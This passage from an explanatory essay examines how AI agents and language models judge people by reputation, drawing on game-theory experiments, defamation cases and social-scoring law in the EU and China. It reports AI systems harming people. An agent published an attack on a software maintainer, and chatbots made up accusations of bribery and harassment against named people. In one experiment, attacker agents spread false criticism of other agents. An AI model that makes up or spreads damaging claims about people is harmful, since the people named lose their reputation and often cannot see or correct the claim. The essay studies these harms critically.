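| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3% | 62% | 70% | −8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 27% | 83% | −56 |

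(The last column is the difference between the two columns before it, rounded after subtracting.)

Most of the models fall between image scoring and simple standing. They almost always approve of helping a bad recipient, but differ in how often they excuse refusing to help one. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B lean towards shunning, and only Llama 3.3 70B comes close to stern judging. Newer and larger models were closer to simple standing in most families, but not in Llama or Gemma. All 21 models had come out by early 2025, so none is current, and it is risky to assume that their successors judge in the same way because models differ even within a family.

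The last column shows how much Ann improves her chance of a good mark by helping someone in bad standing. With public reputations and a population of discriminators, a good reputation is worth about b to her. Leaving errors aside, she therefore does better to help a bad person if this gain is above c/b, which is 20 percentage points at b = 5 and c = 1. Only under Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1 does she do best to help good people and refuse bad ones. Under Llama 2 7B she does best to refuse everyone, because even helping a good person raises her chance of a good mark by only 15 points. Under the other 17 models she does best to help everyone, so discriminators have the same problem as under image scoring, though for Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash the gain is only a few points above c/b.

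The choice of judge can also affect whether Shambaugh gets his hour. Suppose the software company's agent gives his welfare a weight w and believes he is in bad standing. If D is the gain in the table, written as a fraction, the condition for helping him from the last section becomes

$$w > \frac{c}{b} - \gamma q D .$$

With c/b = 0.2 and γq = 0.5, the agent helps him if w is above −0.21 when observers use Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts, 0.04 when they use GPT-4o's, and 0.48 when they use Llama 3.3 70B's. An agent with a weight of 0.1 on people in bad standing would help him in the first two cases and refuse him in the third.

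### What happens if everyone adopts the verdicts

Pires and colleagues put the norms into a simulation of 100 people, each of whom always helped, always refused or discriminated. People copied those who did better and occasionally tried a strategy at random. Every observer adopted the model's verdict. Execution and assessment errors each had a probability of 1%, and b was five times c. With public reputations, people helped in about 96% of meetings under norms near stern judging, 75% near simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning.

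Most of the language models' norms fell between 50% and 75%. Llama 3.3 70B did best. GPT-4o's norm is close to simple standing, but it did worse than that would suggest because it gives a good mark to a fifth of the donors who refuse good recipients. Llama 2 7B produced no cooperation.

The order was nearly reversed when reputations were private. Llama 3.3 70B's norm led to almost no cooperation, since private observers who use stern judging agree no more often than chance. Only norms close to image scoring, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, kept cooperation at a moderate level. The shift towards simple standing in newer models would therefore increase cooperation where everybody shares one record and reduce it where people keep their own.

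Simple standing did better in the private-assessment calculation by Morsky and colleagues, but everyone in it was a discriminator and nobody could switch to refusing help.

Widespread use of language models could make reputations either more public or more private. Two companies that give the same model the same facts will probably get the same verdict, which is close to public assessment. If they use different models, they can disagree even with identical facts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B must give opposite verdicts in at least 73% of the cases in which a donor helps a bad recipient. Pires and colleagues simulated only one model at a time and leave mixtures of models for later work.

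They also assume that people adopt the model's opinion completely. They cite evidence that language models can change people's views on political issues, but say nobody has established whether the models can also change how people judge acts of help.

### Names, situations and instructions

The names in the prompts suggested a gender and a region, and both affected the verdicts. Averaged over all the models, changing the gender or region moved the probability of a good mark by up to almost 10 percentage points. The models were more lenient when a woman refused to help a man than when a man refused to help a woman. Regional differences were larger when the donor's and recipient's names suggested different regions.

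The situation mattered more. Some prompts asked for a specific kind of help, such as money, and stated that the recipient would gain more than the donor would lose. With these prompts, the models were almost 40% less likely to excuse a refusal to help a bad person than with vague ones. Models might therefore judge a request from Shambaugh for "help with a problem" differently from one that explains why an hour of the company's time is worth more to him than to the company.

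These effects may do more damage than the simulation suggests. In the simulation, a norm with a 50% chance of approval means that approval is decided at random at every meeting. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer, so most of the variation came from the names, wordings and situations. A person whose name lowers their marks will have the same disadvantage every time, so it won't average out over many meetings.

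Pires and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts for four of the models. One instruction said that the model's opinion could affect whether other people help, and that the goal was to maximize cooperation. With it, Gemini 1.5 Pro approved of helping bad recipients 87% of the time, up from 62%, and of refusing them 44% of the time, down from 70%. This moved the model towards image scoring, which yielded less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging when reputations were public. An instruction to maximize cooperation can therefore reduce cooperation, unless people keep private records.

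Asking models what they would have done in the donor's place had mixed results. Phi-4 excused 84% of refusals to help bad recipients, up from 53%, which brought it close to simple standing. But Llama 3.1 8B approved of only about 43% of donors who helped good recipients, half the share it approved of without the question. When the researchers asked Llama to imagine everyone judging as it did, that figure fell to 2%.

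Judging people in groups is harder still. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, looked for norms that keep people paying into a common pot in three-player games. Under all 128 of the most successful norms, a player should contribute if both partners are good, and a good player should withhold if exactly one of them is bad. Language models became more punitive when they had more social information, but they didn't fully follow this principle. When reputations are unreliable, players who do follow it will sometimes withhold from good partners. If two good partners each have an independent 10% chance of an undeserved bad mark, a good player will withhold 18% of the time.

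### Agents that tell everyone how they were treated

A model gives up nothing when it judges an act in a prompt. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents would give up some of their own payoff to help others. The agents played a donation game under prompts to maximize their own long-term payoff. No two agents met more than once, and only the donor and recipient saw what the donor did. The recipient could then send a message about the donor to everyone, in one of five tones. Before choosing, a donor could read all earlier messages and its own notes.

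Zhu and colleagues prove that helping can be an equilibrium in an endless game of this kind if γ ≥ c/b. This matches the condition of Geng and colleagues when everyone's record is known. Refusing everyone is also an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't settle what the agents will do. The table shows how often they helped when the prompts described the game as endless:

| Model | Without messages | With messages |
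|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Each figure is an average over only five runs, in which each agent was a donor four times. The results for Qwen3 and Gemini varied widely from run to run.

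When the prompts gave the game a known end, a self-interested agent had no reason to help. Nobody could reward it for helping in the last round, which removed the reason to help in the round before, and so on. The models that reason at length before answering then mostly refused, even with messages, while some of the chat models, which answer directly, went on helping. The reasoning models' generosity in the endless game therefore seems to have depended on what it would earn them. The prompts called for this, but it means the high rates of help aren't evidence of considerateness.

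The agents usually praised donors who helped. After a refusal, reasoning models mostly criticized the donor, while chat models mostly wrote neutral comments. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 and didn't tell the agents which meant "good", cooperation fell sharply. The learning agents of Anastassacos and colleagues had the same difficulty. Telling the language models what the numbers meant made the drop smaller, but several still cooperated less than they did with written messages.

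Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that never helped, praised each other and published false criticism of everybody else. With most of the models, ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Zhu and colleagues explain that capable agents compared the messages with their own experience and gave less weight to false ones. This defence would do little for Shambaugh, because the software company's agent has never dealt with him or with the agent that attacked him.

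### Helping a stranger with a score

The last section suggested testing an agent's motives by letting it choose when nobody would find out what it chose. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with five small models that anyone can download. Each model played a single round against a stranger, and both players chose at the same time. If both cooperated, each got 3 points, and if both refused, each got 1. If only one cooperated, that player got 0 and the other got 5.

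The model received the stranger's image score, from −5 to 5, and a short history that matched it. In half of the trials, the prompt included a statement that future opponents would see the model's choice, and in the other half it included a promise of anonymity.

| | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with high-scoring strangers compared with low-scoring ones | 53 points | 37 points |
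| Extra cooperation when others would see the choice | 12 points | 4 points |
| Cooperation with no information about the stranger | 60% | 20% |

The reasoning models were Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, and the instruction-tuned ones were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B.

A stranger's score affected cooperation much more than being seen did. Even in anonymous single rounds, where a purely self-interested player would always refuse, the reasoning models generally cooperated more with strangers who had higher scores. An agent whose concern for others rose with their reputation would behave this way. But people also behave this way in many of the texts that models learn from, so the result doesn't show that the models give any weight to the stranger's welfare. The one sign of exploitation was that, in anonymous rounds, the reasoning models sometimes refused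 strangers with a perfect score of 5 more often than those with a 4.

A single sentence in the prompt can also greatly change how such small models behave. In a separate test with repeated meetings, Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 points more with generous partners than with exploitative ones. The gap grew to 80 points after a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the best total. A similar reminder did not improve the behaviour of an instruction-tuned model.

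### Agents that choose whom to deal with

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built RepuNet, a system in which agents can respond to another agent's bad reputation by refusing to help it or by avoiding it altogether. After each meeting, an agent writes a description of its partner with a score from −1 to 1, and a similar assessment of itself. It can gossip about the partner to others, and it decides whether to stay connected for future meetings.

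They tested groups of 20 agents, all running GPT-4o mini, some with instructions to care about the group and others to look after themselves. In one scenario the agents played a prisoner's dilemma. In another, they chose whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, who could divide the proceeds as promised or keep more. Cooperation in the final five rounds, averaged over five runs, was:

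| System | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In Ren and colleagues' study, gossip added little once agents kept reputations based on their own meetings. In Zhu and colleagues' game, messages raised GPT-4o mini's cooperation from 36% to 99%. The difference makes sense, because Ren and colleagues' agents could meet the same partners again and so rely partly on direct reciprocity. It is hard to tell which part of their reputation system mattered, because the version without reputations removed agents' assessments of themselves as well as of others. Writing about their own reputations after every meeting might encourage agents to cooperate even if no other agent responded to what they wrote.

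About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip, in which negative stories are more common. A bias towards praise would protect people from unfair attacks but make it harder to learn who refuses to help.

Agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and cut off agents with bad reputations. This protects the cluster, but it could make mistakes last longer, because an agent that nobody will deal with has no chance to repair its reputation by helping others.

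### How a claim could pass from one model to another

The agents in these experiments had real acts to talk about, but language models also make up claims about people. Krueger and Osler (2025), in *AI Gossip*, argue that some of these claims are best understood as gossip. They define gossip as telling someone about an absent person, where the information isn't common knowledge and usually concerns a broken norm. They stress that chatbots have no feelings or motives, and base the comparison on the form and effects of what chatbots produce.

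Their main example is Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at The New York Times. In February 2023 he published an account of a long conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. The chatbot had called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then restricted it. Friends and readers later sent Roose screenshots of hostile comments about him from other companies' chatbots. Google's Gemini criticized his "focus on sensationalism". Meta's Llama 3 produced several paragraphs about his faults and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

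AI researchers, including some who had worked on Bing, thought that other companies had probably collected online discussions of the Sydney story and trained their models on them. The models would then have learned to associate Roose with the end of a well-known chatbot. Krueger and Osler go further and call this gossip between bots. As far as they know, no person had accused Roose of manipulating Sydney or of sensationalism, so they argue that the accusations must have started with the bots.

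This evidence is weak. A widely discussed article attracts a lot of criticism, and Krueger and Osler may have missed some of it. Even if they didn't, each model could have produced its own hostile comments from the same news stories, without learning from another model's output. Showing that a claim had passed between models would require tracing it from one model's output into another's training data or search results.

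A false claim about somebody could still spread from one model to another without any person reading it. One model makes the claim, and an agent posts it online. A program that collects training data copies the page, or another agent finds it in a search, and a second model repeats the claim. When people gossip, a wildly implausible story makes the hearer trust the speaker less, which gives speakers a reason to restrain themselves. Krueger and Osler call gossip between bots "feral" because it has no such restraint. Many of the agents studied by Zhu and colleagues did discount false messages, which suggests that this view is too strong, but those agents could compare the messages with their own experience.

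Checking where a claim came from would also help, but chatbots have been poor at this. Krueger and Osler cite a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which asked ChatGPT to identify the sources of 200 quotations. Its answers were partly or entirely wrong in 153 cases, and it expressed uncertainty in only seven.

### Which harms are documented

Krueger and Osler describe three further cases, all from 2023. ChatGPT falsely stated that the mayor of an Australian region had gone to prison for bribery, and OpenAI was threatened with a defamation suit. It falsely stated that an American radio host had been accused of embezzling from a non-profit, and the host sued. It also stated that the legal scholar Jonathan Turley had been accused of sexually harassing students on a trip to Alaska, citing a Washington Post article that doesn't exist.

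The false claims in these cases are well documented, and two of them led to legal action or the threat of it. Krueger and Osler don't report that anyone lost a job, a loan or a home as a result. They suggest that an employer who asked a chatbot about Roose might have hesitated to hire him, but this is conjecture. They also mention SafeRent, which agreed to stop using its tenant-screening algorithm after renters sued it for discrimination. That case shows that automated ratings can affect where people live, but the ratings came from a screening system, not a story invented by a chatbot.

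The attack on Shambaugh goes further than the 2023 cases because comments from readers who sided with the agent show some harm to his reputation. It is still conjecture that another agent has read the attack and treated him worse because of it.

People can also plant claims for bots to spread. Krueger and Osler cite a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC about as many as 1,000 suspected bots that amplified false stories about Sikhs in Canada. They write that the campaign led to violent clashes outside temples and conclude that it worked. But according to the report's headline, the bots spread fake news "in wake of" clashes at a Hindu temple, so at least some of the violence came first. The accounts were only suspected of being bots, and bots don't need a language model to repost other people's messages.

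False claims are hard to correct when the person they are about can't see them. A chatbot can give different users different answers to the same question, and Roose learned about the hostile ones only because people sent him screenshots. Vague claims are also harder to disprove than specific ones. Turley could point out that the article didn't exist and that he had never taken students to Alaska, but someone whom a chatbot describes as unreliable or difficult to work with has no comparable facts to point to.

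## When reputation-based care becomes social scoring

If chatbots describe someone as unreliable, that person may find out only when AI agents start turning them down. Turning someone down for this reason could be illegal in the European Union, where Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act bans social scoring. The article's wording gives a fairly precise test for when using a person's record is prohibited.

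### What the EU bans

The ban applies to anyone who sells or uses an AI system that evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time". The system must rely on their social behaviour, or on personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts. The score must also lead to worse treatment of at least one of these kinds:

- People fare worse in social contexts unrelated to the ones the data came from.
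- People fare worse in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret these conditions broadly. A score can be a label as well as a number, so "gatekeeper" could count. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. The ban can apply even if the person suffers no damage, as long as others are treated better. It can also apply when the score comes from another organization and a human makes the final decision, provided that the score plays an important enough part in that decision. Calling the difference a reward doesn't necessarily avoid the ban, because favouring some people means treating others less favourably.

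The guidelines contain many examples, and some of them make instructive pairs:

| Banned | Allowed |
|---|---|
| An insurer sets life insurance premiums using a bank's unrelated data on what customers spend | A car insurer raises a premium in proportion to speeding recorded by a device in the car |
| A welfare agency looks for fraud using a spouse's nationality, social media behaviour and performance at work | A company looks for fraud using a customer's transactions and past dealings |
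| A credit agency decides on a housing loan using unrelated personal characteristics | A lender uses income, expenses and debts |
| A municipality withdraws benefits from people who return library books late or volunteer too little | A shop offers faster refunds to customers who return few products, and everyone else keeps the standard process |

Both columns include systems that treat people according to their conduct. The allowed ones use data relevant to the decision, and their consequences fit the conduct.

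The ban protects people but not companies or software, so it doesn't cover the blockchain registries that rate AI agents. It also wouldn't cover refusing to deal with the software company because of its record, unless the record adds up scores of individual employees and directly affects them. Customers' ratings of drivers or hosts are normally outside the ban because they only combine human opinions, but they can fall under it if an AI system mixes them with other information. According to *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

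### Applying the test to a considerate agent

If the software company's agent reads the attack on Shambaugh, decides he is bad and sends him a stock answer, this is probably not social scoring in the legal sense. The European Commission says that a one-time rating based on a single context shouldn't be enough to count as social scoring. His conduct as a software maintainer is also somewhat relevant to a request for technical help, and an hour of free help is a small loss.

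Now suppose the agent keeps a reputation ρ for everyone who writes to it, updates it after every message, and gives each person's welfare the weight w(ρ) regardless of what they ask for. The agent is then evaluating people over a period of time. Someone who sent a rude email about an invoice might get less attention when they report a dangerous fault. This is much closer to the first kind of banned treatment. Models of the donation game don't reveal the problem because they contain only one kind of help.

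A designer could instead keep a separate record for each kind of dealing k, so that the agent's objective becomes

$$\text{own reward} \;+\; \sum_i \sum_k w(\rho_{ik})\, U_{ik} .$$

Here ρᵢₖ reflects only how person i has behaved in dealings of kind k, and Uᵢₖ is the part of their welfare at stake in those dealings. A rude email about an invoice would then affect only later emails about invoices.

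Keeping a separate record for each kind of dealing weakens the incentive to help, because the consequences of refusing arrive later. With one record, Geng and colleagues' condition requires the chance q that a donor knows the recipient's reputation to exceed c/(γb), which is 0.22 at b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9. With four equally common kinds of dealing, the next one of the same kind comes four meetings later on average, and q has to exceed 0.29, a modest increase. The incentive weakens more when people give one kind of help and need another. A volunteer who reviews other people's code but never needs a review could refuse everyone without losing anything.

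The theory does better at keeping the penalty proportionate to the harm. Under simple standing with public assessment, someone who refuses to help a recipient with a good reputation denies them a benefit of 5, and loses 5 on average before regaining a good reputation. But the loss matches the harm only because a new act replaces the old reputation. If a bad report still counts against someone for their next ten requests, they lose 50 for a single refusal.

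### Enforcement so far

The ban has applied since February 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an online complaints tool for systems that the AI Office supervises, which requires complainants to identify themselves and describe what happened. National authorities are responsible for most other systems, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*, which still lists social scoring among the banned practices. The Danish authority, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced its first completed inspections for banned practices in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026).

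New bans in Article 5 took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. None of these reports mentions a penalty for social scoring.

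Companies that act on ratings already face penalties under another law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are made without real human involvement. In August 2026, National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reported that a European data protection authority had fined an online platform where people earned money. The platform had automatically closed accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and 171 people had complained. The platform can still appeal.

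Customer ratings are relevant to somebody's work on such a platform, so the case might not have met the AI Act's test for unrelated contexts. The authority objected that no human had assessed the decisions. The same objection would apply to an agent that automatically rejects job applicants because of what it finds online, but probably not to one that refuses an hour of free help, because the effect is too small.

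### China's records and blacklists

The Chinese government does not give every citizen a single score, though many people believe it does. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (April 2025) reported that there was still no comprehensive social score, but that citizens were no better protected from state control. The belief may come partly from city trials that gave residents points and from private scores that technology companies offered their customers.

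China's social credit system is a collection of records, blacklists and penalties, and much of it concerns businesses. The best-known list that includes individuals is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who could obey a court judgment, usually by paying a debt, but don't. They can lose the right to buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. This is an example of joint punishment, in which one authority lists somebody and others impose their own penalties. Interesse reports in *China’s Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* that businesses listed for serious dishonesty can lose access to government funds, tax incentives and securities offerings. She adds that lists for particular industries are growing too, including in real estate and internet services.

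Joint punishment penalizes people in one context for what they did in another, which the EU's first test addresses. However, the EU's ban wouldn't cover a blacklist that officials compile by hand, because it involves no AI. Whether the contexts are unrelated is also debatable. Someone who can afford to fly can perhaps afford to pay their debts, but that reasoning wouldn't justify keeping them out of a library.

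The central government has tried to set limits. According to China Justice Observer, a legal information site, guidance from December 2020 requires authorities to follow the law when they record dishonest conduct, put somebody on a list or impose a penalty. To prevent abuse, they must also define precisely which information counts. Beijing Review, a state magazine, wrote in 2025 that authorities would stop the use of private information, or information unrelated to credit, in credit evaluations, and that penalties didn't affect defaulters' basic living needs. These official statements of what should happen don't show how closely local authorities comply.

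China's detailed rules on social credit are still changing. As of January 2026, the country had not yet enacted a national social credit law, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. In February, the government published new drafts of its list of permitted penalties and its catalogue of permitted information, the law firm CMS reports.

People and companies with a bad record can apply for "credit repair". According to CMS's *Corporate reputation in China*, under rules in force since 1 April 2026, if a company's application succeeds, the operators of credit platforms remove the negative record and may no longer use it or share it with authorities. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Working Plan for Further Improving the Public Credit Information Repair Mechanism* (2024) calls repair a right.

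China is moving closer to an overall rating for companies than to one for citizens. LexisNexis' *State Council Issues Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System* summarizes a 2026 government plan that would unify the rules for evaluating companies' credit, update evaluations after companies repair their credit, and provide channels for objections. One purpose of evaluating companies is ordinary lending. China's State Council reports that by February 2025 banks and other lenders had issued 37.3 trillion yuan (about $5.2 trillion) in loans through a platform that gives them credit information about small firms.

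### A social score that nobody designed

A social score could also develop without anyone planning it. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe how this might happen in a welfare system and call it "implicit social scoring". The multi-agent part is a forecast. As far as they know, no welfare system uses interacting AI agents yet, and they don't claim the outcome is inevitable.

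In their scenario, citizens have agents that apply for benefits, and authorities have agents that check applications and look for fraud. It then unfolds like this:

1. An authority's agent assesses an application. It may not use the applicant's ethnicity, but it uses postcode, education and spending, which correlate with ethnicity. It wrongly labels the applicant "high risk".
2. Agents at other authorities receive the label without the data behind it, and treat it as a fact about the applicant.
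3. These agents also use similar data and methods, so their own assessments come out the same way. Each treats the others' agreement as confirmation.
4. The authorities inspect people with the label more often and give others faster service. More inspections uncover more irregularities, which seems to confirm that the label was right.
5. People with the label apply for fewer benefits or change how they apply. The agents count this as suspicious, or as a sign that fewer people need help, and authorities reduce their budgets.
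6. People stop trusting the authorities and withdraw, or their agents withdraw on their behalf.

Darius and colleagues expect some human supervisors to remain, but think heavy workloads and pressure to cut costs would lead these supervisors to accept the agents' judgements.

They don't estimate how likely these steps are. If the first step had a 70% chance of happening, and each later step had a 70% chance of following the one before it, the chance of all six steps happening would be only about 12%. But a person can suffer serious harm by the fourth step, and the chance of getting that far would be 24%. The evidence is also stronger for some steps than for others. Authorities have already used automated systems that produced and passed on risk scores, but the idea that agents would develop shared norms about citizens comes from theory and laboratory experiments.

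### What SyRI shows about the forecast

Their main precedent is SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a system the Dutch government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. The Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind it in 2020, and its judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, describes how the system worked.

SyRI could link 17 categories of data from public bodies, including data on work, taxes, housing and benefits. A risk model gave points for each warning sign, such as a bank balance that had grown very rapidly within a year, and gave more points for less likely signs. If the total passed a threshold, analysts checked the case, and the minister could send a risk report about the person to the participating authorities. Police and prosecutors could also ask for it. The report could stay in a register for two years. People could ask whether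 they were in the register, but nobody had to tell them when a report was made.

The court ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life because nobody outside the government could check how the system chose people. The government had refused to reveal the warning signs, arguing that citizens who knew them could adjust their conduct. Secrecy makes some sense for catching fraud, since cheats could learn to hide the signs, but it fits badly with indirect reciprocity, which works by getting people to adjust their conduct. A secret score may still deter fraud in general, but an honest person can't learn from it how to avoid a bad mark or get rid of one.

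SyRI is good evidence that authorities can share a person's risk score without that person's knowledge. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the forecast. The government described the model as a simple decision tree, and the court assumed that SyRI didn't use deep learning, though it couldn't check this. Authorities also weren't allowed to punish anyone based on a risk report alone.

Darius and colleagues treat SyRI as a prime example of institutionalized discrimination, but the court's finding was narrower. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court said this wasn't necessarily disproportionate, but saw a risk that the system would make biased connections, for instance with immigrant backgrounds. It found that nobody could tell whether safeguards had dealt with that risk, because of the secrecy.

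The court also accepted that the government had a pressing need to fight fraud. It cited undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud. The government lost because of how it used people's records, and could have kept a system with better safeguards.

### How copies of one model become a single judge

The third step of the forecast doesn't require agents to exchange anything. Suppose five companies use agents that run the same language model, and Ann writes to all five. Each agent searches for her name, finds the same page and judges whether she is trustworthy. Because they run the same model, agents with similar instructions will usually reach the same verdict. The web serves as their shared record and the model as their shared assessment rule, so the companies can treat her alike without a central database.

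Darius and colleagues make the same point about agents in welfare systems, whose agreement may reflect shared design and training data instead of the truth. The effect on Ann can be large even if the agents agree only some of the time. Suppose a false page misleads each agent with probability e. With probability s, an agent gives the verdict its model typically gives, and otherwise it reaches one independently. The chance that all k agents refuse her is

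$$e\,[\,s + (1-s)\,e\,]^k \;+\; (1-e)\,[\,(1-s)\,e\,]^k .$$

With e = 0.1 and five agents, it works out like this:

| Share of verdicts that come from the common model (s) | Average number of refusals | Chance that all five refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10% |

The average number of refusals doesn't change, so a company that measured only its own agent's accuracy wouldn't notice anything wrong. But Ann's chance of being shut out completely rises from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

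Agreement among agents is also much weaker evidence when they are copies of each other. Suppose agents are right 90% of the time, whether the person is good or bad. If five independent agents all judge Ann to be bad, their verdicts multiply the odds that she is bad by 9⁵, or 59,049. If the five always agree because they are copies, their verdicts multiply the odds by only 9, as a single verdict would. An agent that counts four earlier refusals by copies as four separate opinions will become far too confident.

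In practice s will usually be below 1, because companies give their agents different instructions and information. But using different models doesn't always help, because nearly all the models Pires and colleagues tested usually disapproved of refusing a good person. A false story that Ann had refused one would turn most of them against her. They would disagree about a story that she had refused a bad person.

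A single judge can also be easier to correct. If somebody takes down the false page, or the developer trains the model to give such pages less weight, all five agents may change their verdict at once. Relying on one model involves the same trade-off between agreement and shared error as relying on a public panel.

### Gossip, blacklists and AI agents compared

People have always treated one another according to reputation. The table compares how this tends to work when villagers gossip, when a state keeps a blacklist, and when AI agents search for a person's name:

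| | Village gossip | State blacklist | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across contexts | Wide within the village, little beyond it | As wide as the rules on joint penalties allow | Wherever an agent searches for the name |
| Duration | Until people forget or see better conduct | Until a fixed date or successful repair | As long as the page or the agent's notes last |
| Proportionality | Varies with each neighbour's feelings | Depends on the law and on how officials apply it | Depends on each agent's design, and nobody adds up the refusals |
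| Shared judgement | Partial, since people know different things | Complete, since everyone uses one list | High if agents share a model and sources, otherwise mixed |
| Means of appeal | Talking to people directly | Formal objection, if the person knows about the entry | Often none, because the person doesn't know why an agent refused |

These tendencies have exceptions. A village can ruin someone for life, and most people didn't know to ask about SyRI's register. AI agents could combine the reach of a blacklist with the informality of gossip. Someone on a blacklist can complain to the office that runs it, and someone people gossip about can move to another town. Neither remedy would help a person whom unconnected agents refuse because of the same web page.

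A designer can change every entry in the last column. For example, a designer can build agents that keep separate records for separate contexts, ignore old reports, and tell people why they were refused. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI agents have to be worse than gossiping neighbours, who can't be redesigned this way.

### The case for treating people according to their record

There are good reasons to let agents act on reputations. People already do so, as the experiments showed, and few would call it social scoring if a shopkeeper stopped giving credit to someone who never paid. The Maghribi traders agreed not to hire known cheats, which protected each trader from people who had cheated others.

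An agent that ignores conduct also rewards exploiters, who get the same help as everyone else and keep what they save by refusing to help others. If millions of people rely on such agents, the agents' generosity could weaken a norm that people now enforce themselves.

An agent without access to people's records may also judge them on worse grounds. For example, a letting agent who can't find out whether a tenant pays the rent may guess from the tenant's name or address. People can at least control their conduct, and a good record can protect them from prejudice about their group.

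The EU's ban on social scoring doesn't prohibit indirect reciprocity in itself. The European Commission's guidelines allow companies to look for fraud and online platforms to profile users for safety, as long as the data is relevant and the consequences are proportionate.

The argument for excluding cheats also doesn't support everything a reputation system might do. For deterrence to work, enough people have to learn of a refusal, recognize it as bad and respond to it, but cheats don't have to lose everyone's help or lose it forever. Secrecy weakens deterrence when people need to know which conduct to avoid. Extending a penalty to other contexts can help, because someone who cheats once in a market and never returns won't suffer from a bad reputation there. This is the strongest practical reason to share records across contexts, but it applies mostly to serious cheating. The more serious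 the conduct, the easier it is to justify a wider penalty under the EU's second test.

### Five refusals over one false report

Suppose Ann is a freelance translator, and a web page falsely claims she took a client's deposit and never did the work. Over the next month she writes to five organizations: a translation agency that might hire her, the software company, a letting agency, a dentist and a charity that lends out equipment. Each has an agent that searches for her name, finds the page and turns her away. Each refusal leaves her worse off by 5.

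The defender of exclusion can justify some of these refusals better than others. If the claim were true, the translation agency would have good reason to avoid her, because it would be taking the same risk as the client. The letting agency could argue that someone who keeps a deposit might not pay rent, and the charity could worry about its equipment. But the claim seems to have little to do with a dentist's appointment or free technical help, so the objection about unrelated contexts is strong for those two refusals and weak for the translation agency's.

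How long the exclusion lasts counts against the agents in every case. Someone who really had cheated a client could repay them and ask for the page to be changed, but Ann cheated nobody, so she has nobody to repay. She may go on to complete ten translations on time, but satisfied clients rarely publish articles about it, so the false page will probably remain the most striking thing an agent finds. A defender of exclusion has no reason to want this, because a reputation gives someone no incentive to behave well if good conduct can't improve it.

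Each refusal is proportionate, but the five together are not. If the deposit was worth 5 to the client, each refusal matches the alleged harm, but Ann loses 25 in total. None of the five organizations knows about the others, and each can truthfully say that it refused her only once. The AI Act doesn't clearly solve this, because authorities would examine what each organization did with its own system. They would have a better case against a company that sold all five a ready-made score for people like Ann, since the ban also covers putting such a system on the market.

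If the five agents are copies of one model, their shared judgement is a single mistake, so the translation agency can't cite the other four refusals to support its own. If the agents were independent, at least four of the five would probably have helped Ann. Defenders of exclusion should also want independent agents, because a mistaken penalty protects nobody and makes good conduct less worthwhile.

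Ann can't appeal, because nobody has told her about the page. The simplest remedy is for each agent to give its reason when it refuses. She could then point out that the page names no client and offer references from real ones. A cheat could deny the claim too, so an agent shouldn't accept a denial without evidence. But the translation agency can protect itself without settling who is right, by paying her only after she delivers the work. A cheat would then have no deposit to keep, and an honest translator would lose little by waiting.

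Her legal position depends on how each refusal affected her. Losing a job or a home to an automated decision could be significant enough for the GDPR to let her ask for a human review. Losing the hour of technical help almost certainly wouldn't be. In that case, whoever designs the agent has to decide how much help she should get while the claim remains unresolved.

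## How much care to give people with a bad record or none

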